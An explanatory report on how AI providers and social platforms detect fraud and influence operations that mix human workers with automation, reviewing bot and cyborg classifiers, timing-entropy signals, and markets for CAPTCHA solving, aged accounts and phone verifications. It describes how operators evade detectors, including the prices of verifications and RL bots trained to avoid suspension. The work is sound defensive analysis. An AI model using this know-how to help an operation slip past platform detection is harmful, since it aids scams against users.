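# Detecting AI misuse by operations that mix human operators and automation

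## What hybrid operations are and how they are watched

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, search their own records for customers who use the models to defraud, spy on or mislead other people. Many of the abusive operations they find are hybrid operations, in which people and software each do part of the work. Staff write some of the prompts by hand, scripts send others, and a worker steps in where a machine would arouse suspicion. The people who run a hybrid operation or work in it are its operators, and the company whose model they use is the provider.

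A romance scam can combine automation with human work. A script sends the same friendly opening line to several thousand phone numbers. When somebody answers, the script transfers the chat to a worker, who uses a language model to draft a warm response in the victim's language, changes a phrase and sends it. A colleague takes over once the conversation turns to money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam roughly like this, very likely run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who clicked on an advertisement and human staff joined in later.

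### Bots, sock puppets and cyborgs

Most of the vocabulary for such mixtures comes from research on social media, and it is inconsistent. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces the use of "bot" for web crawlers, chat programs, hijacked computers that send spam, and automated Twitter accounts. The often-repeated figure that bots produce more than half of all web traffic mainly concerns crawlers, which don't interact with people. Reporters covering Russian interference in the 2016 US election used "Russian bots" for accounts that paid staff ran by hand.

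In this report, a bot is an account run by software that posts or replies without a person behind each message. A sock puppet is a false persona that a person runs by hand, which is the meaning Gorwa and Guilbeault recommend.

Accounts run partly by a person and partly by a program are harder to classify. In *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (2010), Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues called them "cyborgs", meaning "either bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots". Their typical cyborg is harmless. Someone sets a program to post headlines from a news feed and occasionally logs in to chat with friends. Before building a classifier to tell humans, bots and cyborgs apart, they labelled several thousand accounts by eye, counting an account as a cyborg if it showed evidence of both human and automated activity.

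Gorwa and Guilbeault object that no one has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg, or how much human attention makes a bot one. It is unclear whether the term covers a user who schedules posts with Tweetdeck, a widely used tool for managing Twitter accounts, or the BBC, if its account tweets automatically and an editor looks in occasionally. During the 2017 British general election, some volunteers lent their real profiles to campaign software, which sent messages the volunteers had not typed. Chu and colleagues avoid the question by labelling an account a cyborg if it shows any visible trace of both human and automated activity. That rule works for a study of who uses Twitter, but as a ground for suspicion it would cover many press offices. Gorwa and Guilbeault also warn that a platform with a vague enough definition can remove nearly any account whose politics it dislikes.

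Their objection holds. The term "cyborg" also describes a single account, while the abuse happens at the level of the operation. The romance scam above might contain no cyborgs, because scripts could run some accounts entirely and workers could run the rest. A detector that checked each account for a mix of human and machine behaviour would find none.

A more useful description specifies whether a person or software chooses the target, writes the message, and sends it, without relying on the threshold.

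| Activity | Who chooses the target | Who writes the message | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppet in a political argument | Person | Person | Person |
| Simple spam bot | Software | Software, from a template | Software |
| Romance scam, first contact | Software, by criteria that staff set | Model | Software |
| Romance scam, after the victim replies | Person | Model, with a person's edits | Person |
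| Online shop's reminder about an unfinished order | Software, by criteria that staff set | Model | Software |

The scam divides work between people and automation differently in its first and second messages, and a single label for the whole operation would hide that change. The shop's reminder gets exactly the same answers as the scam's first message because the questions cover only how the work is divided, not whether it is honest.

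Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking operations in which AI agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, and notes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a human directed every step. Even in the highly automated cases, people stayed heavily involved in picking targets, reviewing results and turning stolen material into money. People therefore still tend to make the main decisions when software does most of the writing and sending.

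### What a provider sees and what a platform sees

The three questions also help identify who holds the evidence. If operators write with a model, its provider has the drafts. If they send messages through a social network or messaging app, that platform has the traffic. Their choice of targets may leave traces with both companies, or with neither if they bought a list of phone numbers.

A provider organises its records by account, the registered identity of a person or an organisation. Customers reach the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests. Each conversation or agent run is a session. A session normally starts without memory of earlier ones, so a worker who translates forty messages to the same victim may do it in forty sessions with no visible connection.

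Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* describes the data the company collects about consumers, including prompts and outputs, payment information, device type, dates and times of access, and IP address, which also gives a rough location. The version that took effect on July 8, 2026 also covers identity-verification data, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Business customers come under separate agreements, and the provider may know which company holds the account but very little about the people who use that company's product.

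The great advantage of this position is early detection. Anthropic may find operators while they are still planning an influence campaign and drafting the material, whereas a social media site usually finds them after the posts are circulating. The weakness is that an AI company can't see what happens once the operation goes live. In one case OpenAI had draft emails from a dubious consulting firm to American officials but could not establish whether anyone had sent them. OpenAI's estimate of what the Cambodian romance scam earned relies on figures that the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which they may have had reason to exaggerate to their bosses.

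Even a complete transcript can show no sign of misuse. Anthropic found a dating-app business that passed off AI personas as real people, and the instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary companion or roleplay product. The deception lay in the advertising and the charges for messages, neither of which appeared in any conversation.

A social platform has roughly the opposite view. It holds the posts, followers, activity times and sign-in records, including IP addresses, email addresses and browser details that, as Gorwa and Guilbeault point out, outside researchers never get. It also receives reports from victims. These reports matter a great deal on a private messaging service such as WhatsApp, where chats are end-to-end encrypted and the owner, Meta, cannot ordinarily read them. Meta (2026) describes an optional scam warning for WhatsApp whose underlying model was trained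 on scam conversations that users had reported. The model runs on the user's phone and does not automatically send content to Meta. An AI provider has no comparable stream of complaints, because scam victims seldom know which model, if any, wrote the messages.

The platform cannot see how a text was produced before it was posted. OpenAI watched one user linked to a Russian network generate seven tweets from a single prompt, then found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. OpenAI could tell that the tweets came from one user, while X could see only six accounts with very different followings, including one with more than 600,000 followers and another with 827. However, only X's statistics showed that one tweet had drawn over 150,000 views and another 57, and OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from its user to those accounts.

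Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) explains that scam centres move a victim from one service to the next so that each has "only a limited view" of the whole. In its example, ChatGPT wrote the opening text message, which linked to WhatsApp, and the conversation soon moved to Telegram. The victim's supposed job was to like videos on TikTok, and the money went into a cryptocurrency account. A prompt for a short recruitment message would hardly stand out on ChatGPT, and liking videos is normal activity on TikTok.

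For this reason, many investigations begin with a tip from someone else. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI could then see how the workers built false personas, forged documents and recorded one another's debts, but it did not learn the total losses. Payment records would show more about those losses, but neither company's account of the case uses any.

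Relays make misuse even harder for the provider to detect. A relay is a reseller or proxy service that passes many people's requests to a model through its own accounts. Anthropic reports that such services, some called "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. One account may carry requests from hundreds of unrelated people, some of whom are abusing the model while others don't know which company's model is answering them. The payment details and network address belong to the relay, not to the people using it.

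### Automation in ordinary use

A signal is a measurable feature of an account that is more common in abuse than in ordinary use. Machine-like behaviour, such as requests at perfectly even intervals, activity through the night, or hundreds of near-identical prompts, is measurable, but there is little reason to think that automation as such is more common in abuse.

In a 2010 study of Twitter, Chu and colleagues found that cyborg accounts, which combine human and automated posting, posted more than either humans or bots. A large proportion of them belonged to companies and websites, where a program published the updates and employees occasionally answered customers. The researchers called automation a major feature of legitimate Twitter use.

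An account that is active around the clock on a model provider's service probably belongs to an ordinary customer, because the API exists so that software can send requests. A firm that sorts its incoming mail with a model sends the same instructions thousands of times a day, and a programmer may leave an agent working overnight. Consumers also use automation. Anthropic's 2026 privacy policy, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, lists "agentic sessions", in which the model carries out several steps or takes actions for the user, among the ordinary kinds of use.

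Typing by hand doesn't show that a user is innocent either, because a person often does the most damaging part of a scam. The content of a prompt can also be misleading. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to carry them out, so a fraudulent message in a prompt may well come from the person who received it.

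### How to measure a detector

If no single feature can show whether an account is abusive, a provider has to combine weak signals and accept some mistakes. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 accounts are abusive. The base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive, is then 1 percent. A detector flags 150 accounts, of which 60 are abusive and 90 are innocent.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that are really abusive: 60 of 150, or 40 percent.
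- **Recall** is the share of abusive accounts that the detector flags: 60 of 100, or 60 percent.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of innocent accounts that it flags: 90 of 9,900, or about 0.9 percent.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. In this example, most of the flagged accounts are innocent even though the false positive rate is below 1 percent, because innocent accounts greatly outnumber bad ones. Precision therefore depends on the base rate, and a detector that does well on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad accounts can do badly on a real population.

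Calculating any of these four numbers requires knowing which accounts are truly abusive. Gorwa and Guilbeault call this the "ground truth" problem. Bot detectors learn from accounts that people have labelled, but people are not especially good at recognising bots, and a researcher can never be fully certain that a given account is one. Providers can measure precision more easily because they can investigate the accounts they flag. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires a count of the abusive accounts that nobody caught. Meta banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, some before the centres had put them to use, but recall can't be calculated from that figure without an estimate of how many such accounts Meta missed.

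## How social platforms learned to detect half-automated accounts

Researchers can estimate recall if they first label a sample of accounts by hand. Twitter was the first platform where they did this for half-automated accounts. In October and November 2009, Chu and colleagues collected data on 512,407 accounts and more than 40 million tweets. They found most of the accounts by starting with five random users and working outwards through follower lists. They then labelled 2,000 humans, 2,000 bots and 2,000 cyborgs (half-automated accounts).

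Twitter has changed since Chu and colleagues studied it. A tweet could then hold only 140 characters, so a spammer nearly always had to include a link, and most bots filled their tweets from a template or a news feed. Now a language model can write every post from scratch, and an AI agent can use an ordinary website through a browser. Several of the early signals are less useful as a result, but later work has run into the same trouble with mixed accounts that Chu and colleagues did.

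### The first classifier for cyborgs

Their system has four parts. An entropy component measures how regular the gaps between an account's tweets are, which requires more than 100 tweets. A spam component, like an email filter, learns which pairs of words are common in spam and estimates the probability that a tweet is spam. A third component looks at properties of the account, above all how often it posts links and which program sent each tweet. Bots averaged 0.97 links per tweet and humans 0.29. About 70 percent of human tweets came from Twitter's website or a phone, while about 87 percent of bot tweets came through Twitter's API or an automatic posting tool.

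The last part, the decision maker, combines these features into a score for each class and picks the highest-scoring class. In 2010 the score was a weighted sum. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) replaced the weighted sum with a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose most common prediction becomes the answer.

| True class | Correct in 2010 | Correct in 2012 | Errors in 2010 | Errors in 2012 |
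|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.9% | 98.6% | 5.1% to cyborg | 1.4% to cyborg |
| Cyborg | 82.8% | 91.6% | 9.8% to human, 7.4% to bot | 3.3% to human, 5.1% to bot |
| Bot | 93.7% | 97.7% | 6.3% to cyborg | 2.3% to cyborg |

The average for 2012 is 96.0 percent. The researchers tested the two versions slightly differently. In 2010 they kept 3,000 accounts out of the training data, while in 2012 they pooled all 6,000 and repeatedly trained on nine tenths and tested on the rest.

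Nearly all the errors involve cyborgs. Chu and colleagues found that the cyborgs their system mistook for humans often had owners who replied to followers by hand, which made the timing and choice of device look human. They also point out that a cyborg could count as a bot under a strict policy or as a human under a lenient one. Some of the errors therefore come from disagreement about how to define the categories.

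These scores are probably too high. The people who labelled the accounts looked at links, spam, posting programs and follower numbers, and the classifier uses much the same information, so it partly reproduces their rules. They also discarded accounts they found too difficult to label, which are the ones a platform would most need help with.

Testing the 2012 system on equal numbers of humans, cyborgs and bots also understates how often its bot labels could be wrong in practice. When the researchers ran it on the whole collection, it labelled 53.2 percent of accounts as human, 36.2 percent as cyborgs and 10.5 percent as bots. If those were the true proportions, about 15 percent of the accounts it labelled as bots would be cyborgs, many of them harmless company accounts, even though it mistakes only 5.1 percent of cyborgs for bots.

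Chu and colleagues thought the links a bot posted and the program it used to post would be very hard to disguise. Without these two features, detection accuracy fell to 88.9 percent. Both features depended on how Twitter worked at the time. A romance scam doesn't need a link in its first message, and software that controls a browser can look like a person using the website.

### What regular timing can show

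The best single feature in the 2012 system was entropy, which on its own put 82.8 percent of accounts in the right class. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. To calculate it for an account, sort the intervals between posts into bins, such as "about ten minutes" or "about an hour", and work out the share p of intervals in each bin. Then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the bins and the result is in bits. Take an invented bot that always waits ten minutes. All its intervals fall into one bin, so p is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the bot scores 0 bits. Now take a person whose intervals fall evenly into eight other bins. Each bin has a share of 1/8 and contributes 3/8 of a bit, so the person scores 3 bits.

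This formula ignores the order of the intervals. A script that repeats eight different waits in a fixed sequence also scores 3 bits, although anyone who knows the last wait can predict the next. Chu and colleagues therefore used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next interval is given the previous ones. The fixed sequence scores 0 on that measure. In short records, however, most long sequences of intervals occur only once, which makes the next interval look perfectly predictable. The researchers corrected for this by adding a term that grows with the share of sequences that occur only once.

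Some earlier researchers believed that a Twitter bot could imitate human timing only by tweeting much less. Evidence from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, suggests that irregular timing is an even less reliable sign of a person. Every Moltbook account is supposed to be software, and researchers want to know when a human is telling it what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) relied on the fact that agents normally wake on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its posting intervals divided by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent had a coefficient below 0.5, which Li read as a sign that they ran by themselves. Another 54.8 percent had a coefficient above 1, which Li read as a sign of human prompting, and the rest fell in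 between.

Li found some independent support for this reading. After the site went offline for 44 hours, the agents' owners had to log them in again. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, far more than their normal share.

*Form Without Function* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of its data collection, 99 had irregular timing. Yet their median intervals were below four minutes, and one agent produced 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to type. The two studies count different actions. Li excluded comments because an agent may write them in reaction to others, and an agent that replies whenever people post will have irregular timing because people post at irregular times.

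Regular timing is therefore decent evidence of software, whether on a social platform or in a provider's logs, but irregular timing doesn't show that a person is present. Detectors still use regularity as evidence. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for bots that run on language models, measures how well the record of an account's actions compresses, because repetitive sequences compress better than varied ones. It combines this measure with profile data and text.

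### Accounts that change from day to day

Suppose the ten-minute bot and the person from the example share one account. The script runs it on some days and the person on others, and each produces half of the intervals. The ten-minute bin now has a share of 1/2 and contributes 0.5 bits. The eight other bins each have a share of 1/16 and contribute 0.25 bits, for a total of 2 bits. The account scores 2.5 bits, much closer to the person's 3 than to the bot's 0, so a detector that calculates one figure for the whole history would probably classify it as human. Calculating a separate figure for each day would reveal the script, because its days would score 0 bits and the person's days would score 3.

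In *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media*, Ng, Robertson and Carley (2024) define a cyborg by its switches between bot-like and human-like behaviour. They used an existing bot detector, BotHunter, which gives an account a score between 0 and 1 based on its profile data and the timing of its posts. They scored each account daily and labelled it a bot on days when its score was at least 0.70 and a human on other days. An account counts as a cyborg if its label flips at least three times and its score changes by an average of at least 0.10 across those flips. This method doesn't require thousands of hand-labelled cyborgs.

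The researchers started with tweets about the coronavirus pandemic and the 2020 US election and kept the accounts that appeared in every month of their data, about 3.1 million. They found 357,031 cyborgs in the pandemic set (15.85 percent) and 199,674 in the election set (21.36 percent).

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Ng and colleagues set the minimum number of flips by looking at where the upper quarter of accounts began, so the method was bound to find a lot of cyborgs. The published shares are also almost identical to the shares of accounts with more than three flips, which suggests that the condition about score changes excluded hardly any accounts. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the flips must occur within a month or within the year-long collection, which matters because three flips in a month are much more unusual than three in a year.

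Some flips are certainly errors. An account that scores 0.66 one day and 0.76 the next goes from being labeled human to being labeled bot, although it may only have posted a few more retweets than usual. Ng and colleagues admit that false positives occur and argue that they should balance out over so many accounts. That seems wrong, because random errors give steady accounts extra flips, and a larger sample contains more such accounts.

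A year later, the researchers sorted a sample of about 1 percent of the accounts they had found by hand. In the sample, 36 percent belonged to activists and 27 percent to politicians, celebrities and other well-known people. One politician's account posted information about vaccination centres and local services as well as personal messages. Cyborgs appeared on both sides of the arguments about vaccines and the election.

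Some of these accounts may not have used automation. Ng's summary in *Cyborgs for Strategic Communications on Social Media* says that activists and public figures "deliberately make use of partial automation", but the paper itself allows that a social media manager who retweets a lot by hand may look like a bot for a while. When an account flips between looking human and looking like a bot, its behaviour has changed, but the cause could be a script, a new employee or a busy week.

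The method can also miss mixed accounts. If a script and a person both use the account every day, each day in the example scores 2.5 bits and the label never changes. A romance scam works like this when a worker takes over a chat soon after the victim's first reply. A daily window is too long to separate the script from the person, and a window of a few minutes would contain too few messages to measure.

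*Puppets or partners?* (2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that accounts with real people behind them might pass every test for bots. It uses "cyborg" for the infrastructure that coordinates these accounts, where verified people post material that software has produced. The accounts mislead readers about where the opinions come from and whether they are independent.

### Bots with human writers

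Ng and colleagues had to infer which accounts were mixed, but Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017) built their own for *Social Bots*. With the German television station Pro7, they created 30 fake Twitter profiles. Software found followers, posted and reposted, and gave each profile its own daily rhythm, while people wrote the posts. The researchers rejected automatic writing because it would have cost more than the rest of the system and produced repetitive text. Those reasons no longer hold with current language models.

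The accounts gained about 1,350 followers in eight days. They then promoted two harmless hashtags, which briefly entered the German top 100 but didn't become a real trend. When the researchers revealed the experiment, some followers were amused and others were angry.

To test whether an automatic detector would have caught the accounts, Grimme and colleagues submitted them to BotOrNot, an Indiana University service that used more than 1,150 features to give each account a score between 0 and 1. The 27 accounts that were still active scored between 0.37 and 0.60, with an average of 0.48, and eleven scored above 0.5. Scores this close to the midpoint give little indication of whether a single account is automated.

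The researchers also scored about 1,200 accounts from a random sample of worldwide Twitter traffic and a separate set of German accounts. As a group, their bots scored significantly higher than either. The bots matched the German users on timing, friendships and network, the features that the software had imitated. They differed in grammar, perhaps because the hashtag campaign used so much slang, and in account data such as age, since the profiles were only days old. Grimme and colleagues say in their introduction that detectors cannot significantly distinguish hybrid bots from humans, but their comparison supports a narrower claim. The detector couldn't identify the accounts one at a time, though a platform that had a reason to examine them together might have noticed something unusual.

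The experiment doesn't show how much the human writers contributed. All 30 bots had both human-written texts and humanlike timing, and no comparison group had automatic texts. The random accounts may have included bots, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

Gorwa and Guilbeault went further in 2018 and wrote that "any level of human engagement" is enough to throw off detectors based on account features. That claim is too strong, because the 2012 classifier recognised 91.6 percent of cyborgs. But most of those cyborgs had no reason to hide which of their tweets were automatic. The German bots are a better guide to what an abusive operation would do, because their builders designed them to look like people.

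### Does an account's history survive language models?

The age of the German accounts was one of the few things that looked wrong, and better writing could not have changed it. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) argues that detectors should rely mainly on such information now that language models can rewrite any text.

Katyal used 2,432 Twitter accounts that other people had labelled by hand, 1,387 as human and 1,045 as bots, and trained random forests on two sets of features. One set has 24 features that don't depend on what the account posts, including its age, daily posting rate, numbers of followers and friends, profile completeness and name structure. The other has 12 features from the user's short biography and a single tweet, mostly counts of words, links and hashtags.

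The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Classifiers reached 0.977 with the history features, 0.830 with the content features and 0.981 with both. On 730 accounts kept for testing, the history classifier wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of humans and missed 11.8 percent of bots, compared with 13.0 percent and 32.2 percent for the content classifier.

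Katyal then used a program to make the bots' tweets resemble human ones by removing surplus links, hashtags and mentions, and reducing capital letters and exclamation marks. The content classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, which replaced the content measurements with values typical of humans, it fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 throughout.

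The result was flat because the test changed the text of tweets, and none of the 24 history features uses that text. It is therefore not evidence of how operators would respond to such a detector. Katyal acknowledges this, and also that the rewriting did not involve a language model. The main finding is the 0.977, which comes with some large reservations.

The data are from 2017 and 2018, and the human accounts in them are unusual. They gained an average of 741 followers a day, and Twitter had verified 46 percent of them, compared with 1.8 percent of the users Chu and colleagues collected in 2009. Celebrities are easier to tell from spam bots than ordinary people are. X has also sold verification since 2022, so the badge means less. The content classifier had only one tweet per account to work with, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Bots made up 43 percent of the sample. If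 they made up 1 percent and the error rates stayed the same, about four out of five flagged accounts would belong to humans.

*Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) warns that language models can produce humanlike account data as well as text. They can write convincing names and biographies, but they can't change the date on which the platform registered an account. Katyal's classifier depends much less on names and biographies than on account age. Leaving out either the name features or the profile features lowered its AUC by only about 0.001, while leaving out the rates based on account age lowered it by 0.010.

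Posting rates and follower numbers are less reliable signals, because software can learn to adjust them. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on an artificial social network with 80 bots and 225 recruited participants, of whom 86 were active. The learning programs that controlled the bots received rewards for spreading opinions and penalties whenever a detector suspended one of their accounts. The detector relied on features such as posting frequency and follower growth, so the programs had a direct incentive to find behaviour that it would not flag. The study's best defence combined participants' reports of suspicious accounts with automatic predictions, and did better than either alone.

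Operators can also get around checks on account age by buying old accounts, and Katyal says the 24 features don't solve this problem. The study has no cyborg class, and age may even be misleading for mixed accounts. Among the surviving accounts in Ng and colleagues' pandemic data, cyborgs were on average about ten years old, compared with roughly eight for humans and seven and a half for bots, so a detector that treats older accounts as less suspicious would favour cyborgs.

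Katyal suggests looking instead for a sudden change in behaviour, such as when an account posts about a hobby for six years and then spends six weeks posting coordinated political messages. Katyal didn't test this method, which resembles the search for flips but covers years rather than days. It might expose a sold or stolen account, but it would also flag some people who had become interested in politics, unless the platform could see that other accounts had changed in the same way at the same time.

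## How fraud relies on paid human labour

Operators buy old accounts from a trade that employs people as well as software. Fraudsters also pay people to pass tests that block automated programs, judge which victims are worth pursuing, and keep conversations going. Language models are taking over part of this work, but the older research is still useful because it estimated how much it costs fraudsters to get past each obstacle.

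### Solving puzzles for a tenth of a cent

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, typically a picture of distorted letters, designed so that most people can solve it and most software can't. Websites put one in front of the registration form to stop programs from opening accounts by the thousand. By 2010, a fraudster's software could handle the rest of the registration and send only the picture to a company whose workers typed in the answer.

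Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the trade in human CAPTCHA solving by buying answers from eight companies over about five months and signing up as workers on two of the websites that supplied them. The companies charged from $1 to $20 per thousand answers. At all but one of them, 86 to 89 percent of the answers were correct. The median answer took 14 seconds, and the researchers estimated that the industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

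Wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell quickly because anyone with an internet connection could do the work. Adverts in 2007 offered workers as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs, but by 2010 some earned 50 cents per thousand. To find out where the workers lived, researchers sent them pictures that asked, in 14 languages, for the current time. Most workers retyped the question instead of answering it, but 78 percent of the usable answers matched the time in China.

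The researchers also explained why companies hired people instead of writing better software. Suppose a program that solves one type of puzzle costs $10,000 to write and gets 30 percent right. For the same money, workers at 50 cents per thousand would supply 20 million correct answers, so the program would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it paid for itself. A website could change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one service had tried automated solvers but gave up because they stopped working too soon. People adapted to new puzzles more easily. When Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA based on pictures of cats and dogs, one company was selling answers to it about five weeks later, at twice its normal price.

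Software reads images far better now than it did in 2010, but people are still paid to solve CAPTCHAs by hand. An employee of the security company F5 tried the work and earned roughly $0.0004 per answer, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs are more of an economic barrier than a technical one. They used an earlier estimate that a spam email earns its sender about $0.00001. Paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA costs at least $0.001, so a spammer must send 100 messages from a new email account to recover that cost. If the email provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. The researchers warn that the earnings figure comes from a single study, but the reasoning applies to any check that a fraudster can pay somebody to pass.

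### Accounts made to order

Many buyers found their workers on ordinary freelance websites. For *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 adverts posted on Freelancer.com over seven years and read a random sample of 2,000. They classed 29.2 percent of the sample as abusive. That figure includes a lot of minor nuisance, since the largest group was for articles meant to raise a website's search ranking. Only about 2.7 percent were for accounts or CAPTCHA solving.

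Some websites had by then added a second test, which required new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. The researchers posted their own job adverts to see what accounts cost. Bidders wanted less than a cent per Hotmail account, but $3 to $6 per Craigslist account with a verified phone number. The two services differ in other ways, so the phone check may not explain the whole gap. But when Gmail introduced phone checks, the price of its accounts on underground forums rose to ten times that of other webmail accounts. By 2011, a thousand phone-verified Gmail accounts cost $300.

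The sellers were running hybrid operations themselves. One delivered 500 webmail accounts registered an average of 2.8 seconds apart, which suggests either a program or several teams working at once. This seller charged $20 per hundred accounts while paying other freelancers $10 to $20 per thousand to open accounts on other webmail services. Sellers also stocked old accounts. In three of the eight batches the researchers bought in 2011, the median account was more than two months old, and in one of those, more than a year old.

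Other customers hired a crowd for a single campaign. In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) examined two Chinese websites where customers paid strangers to open accounts or post advertisements and favourable comments. They called this "crowdturfing", from "crowdsourcing" and "astroturfing" (faking grass-roots support). Over about five years, the two sites handled some 79,000 campaigns worth about $3.2 million. Workers earned 11 cents for most posts. Nearly 70 percent of them made less than a dollar in total, while the top 5 percent earned 80 percent of the money.

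Many defences at the time looked for signs of automation, such as instant replies or sudden bursts of activity. These workers were people using real browsers, and they submitted fewer posts around lunch and dinner. On Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, only 2 percent of the workers' accounts had become inaccessible, presumably because Weibo had banned them. The most active 1 percent of workers on Weibo controlled at least 100 accounts each.

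Wang and colleagues also ran nine harmless campaigns of their own, advertising real online shops for $15 per campaign. Six finished within hours. The researchers refused to pay for any post that a spam filter removed within 24 hours, which was close to the site's normal terms. When a filter caught a post, the worker lost about 11 cents in pay and the customer paid nothing, so workers had a reason to keep their accounts looking respectable.

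### What a pool of 1,000 accounts costs

Most large platforms now require a phone number to register, and an industry has grown up to supply them. Companies with thousands of SIM cards receive verification codes and sell them to people who want accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what sellers charge for a verification on each of more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high Japanese price to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

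This market also covers AI providers. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which sellers offer verifications.

An account pool is a set of accounts that one operation holds and rotates through. At the average US price of $0.26 each, verifications for a pool of 1,000 accounts cost $260. The table compares this with the cost at the older prices.

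| What the buyer gets | Period | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA answers, cheapest companies | 2010 | $1 |
| Hotmail accounts | 2011 | $7 |
| Phone-verified Gmail accounts | 2011 | $300 |
| Phone-verified Craigslist accounts | 2011 | $3,000 to $6,000 |
| Phone verifications, Russia | 2024–25 | $80 |
| Phone verifications, United States | 2024–25 | $260 |
| Phone verifications, Japan | 2024–25 | $4,930 |

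The $260 is a minimum because it covers only the phone codes, not the finished accounts, and some codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If the buyer also had to pay for failed attempts, 1,000 working accounts would cost about $1,240 at the first seller's success rate and at most $290 at the second's. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Platforms can recognise many of the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

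Whether the cost of passing a phone check matters depends on the fraud. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial". That is true of a fraudulent investment scheme, where one victim who loses $26,000 covers 100,000 verifications at $0.26 each. But a spammer who earns $0.00001 per email would have to send 26,000 messages to recover the cost of one verification, and a platform has a good chance of noticing that, so the phone check could put the spammer out of business.

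Passing such a check shows that somebody obtained a working phone number, but not that the account's owner is honest, because an operator can hire someone to supply the number. Stricter checks have a similar weakness. *SecuritySnack*, by DomainTools, a company that tracks suspicious websites, describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that stocked some labelled as having passed China's real-name check. Identity checks by AI providers may raise the price of accounts further, but owners can still transfer verified accounts to other people.

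### Judging which victims are worth the time

Solving a CAPTCHA takes seconds and little thought, but choosing a victim takes longer, and a mistake wastes all the work that follows. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) gives the best description of this work, in a study of criminals who took over Google accounts by hand. Most of the researchers worked at Google and could use its internal records. They drew on 14 datasets from 2011 to 2014, including phishing pages, login attempts and several hundred accounts that hijackers had definitely entered.

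The hijackers mostly got passwords by phishing, which means tricking people into typing them into a fake login page or sending them by email. To measure how quickly hijackers used stolen passwords, the researchers entered the details of 200 decoy accounts on 200 fake login pages. Hijackers tried to open a fifth of the accounts within 30 minutes and half within seven hours.

Once inside an account, a hijacker spent an average of three minutes deciding whether it was worth exploiting. Hijackers looked through the contact list and searched the mailbox, most often for "wire transfer" and "bank". They abandoned accounts that seemed unprofitable and spent another 15 to 20 minutes on the rest. Typically they wrote to the victim's friends, claiming to have been robbed on holiday and asking for a loan. They also sent phishing emails to the same people. Over the next 60 days, these contacts' accounts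 were hijacked at 36 times the rate of randomly chosen users' accounts.

Bursztein and colleagues treated this selectiveness as a sign of manual work, because the automated attacks they knew of exploited every account in the same way. Selectiveness would be weaker evidence today, since a language model can read a mailbox and estimate what its owner is worth.

The researchers' other evidence comes from five hijackers whose past activity they could follow for a short period. All five started at about the same time each day, took the same one-hour lunch break and did little at weekends. They also kept a common timetable for working through new passwords and for dividing their time between old and new victims. Each used different IP addresses and had different victims, but they shared tools and some phone numbers. The researchers call this evidence circumstantial, and five people are a small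 sample. None of this behaviour would have looked odd in a single account, and it was suspicious only because five apparently separate people matched so closely.

Within a single account, the hijackers were very hard to spot because they searched for emails, set up filters and changed passwords, as ordinary users do. They were also rare, with about nine cases per million active users per day. A detector that caught all nine but wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the other users would flag about 1,000 innocent users a day, so its precision would be below 1 percent.

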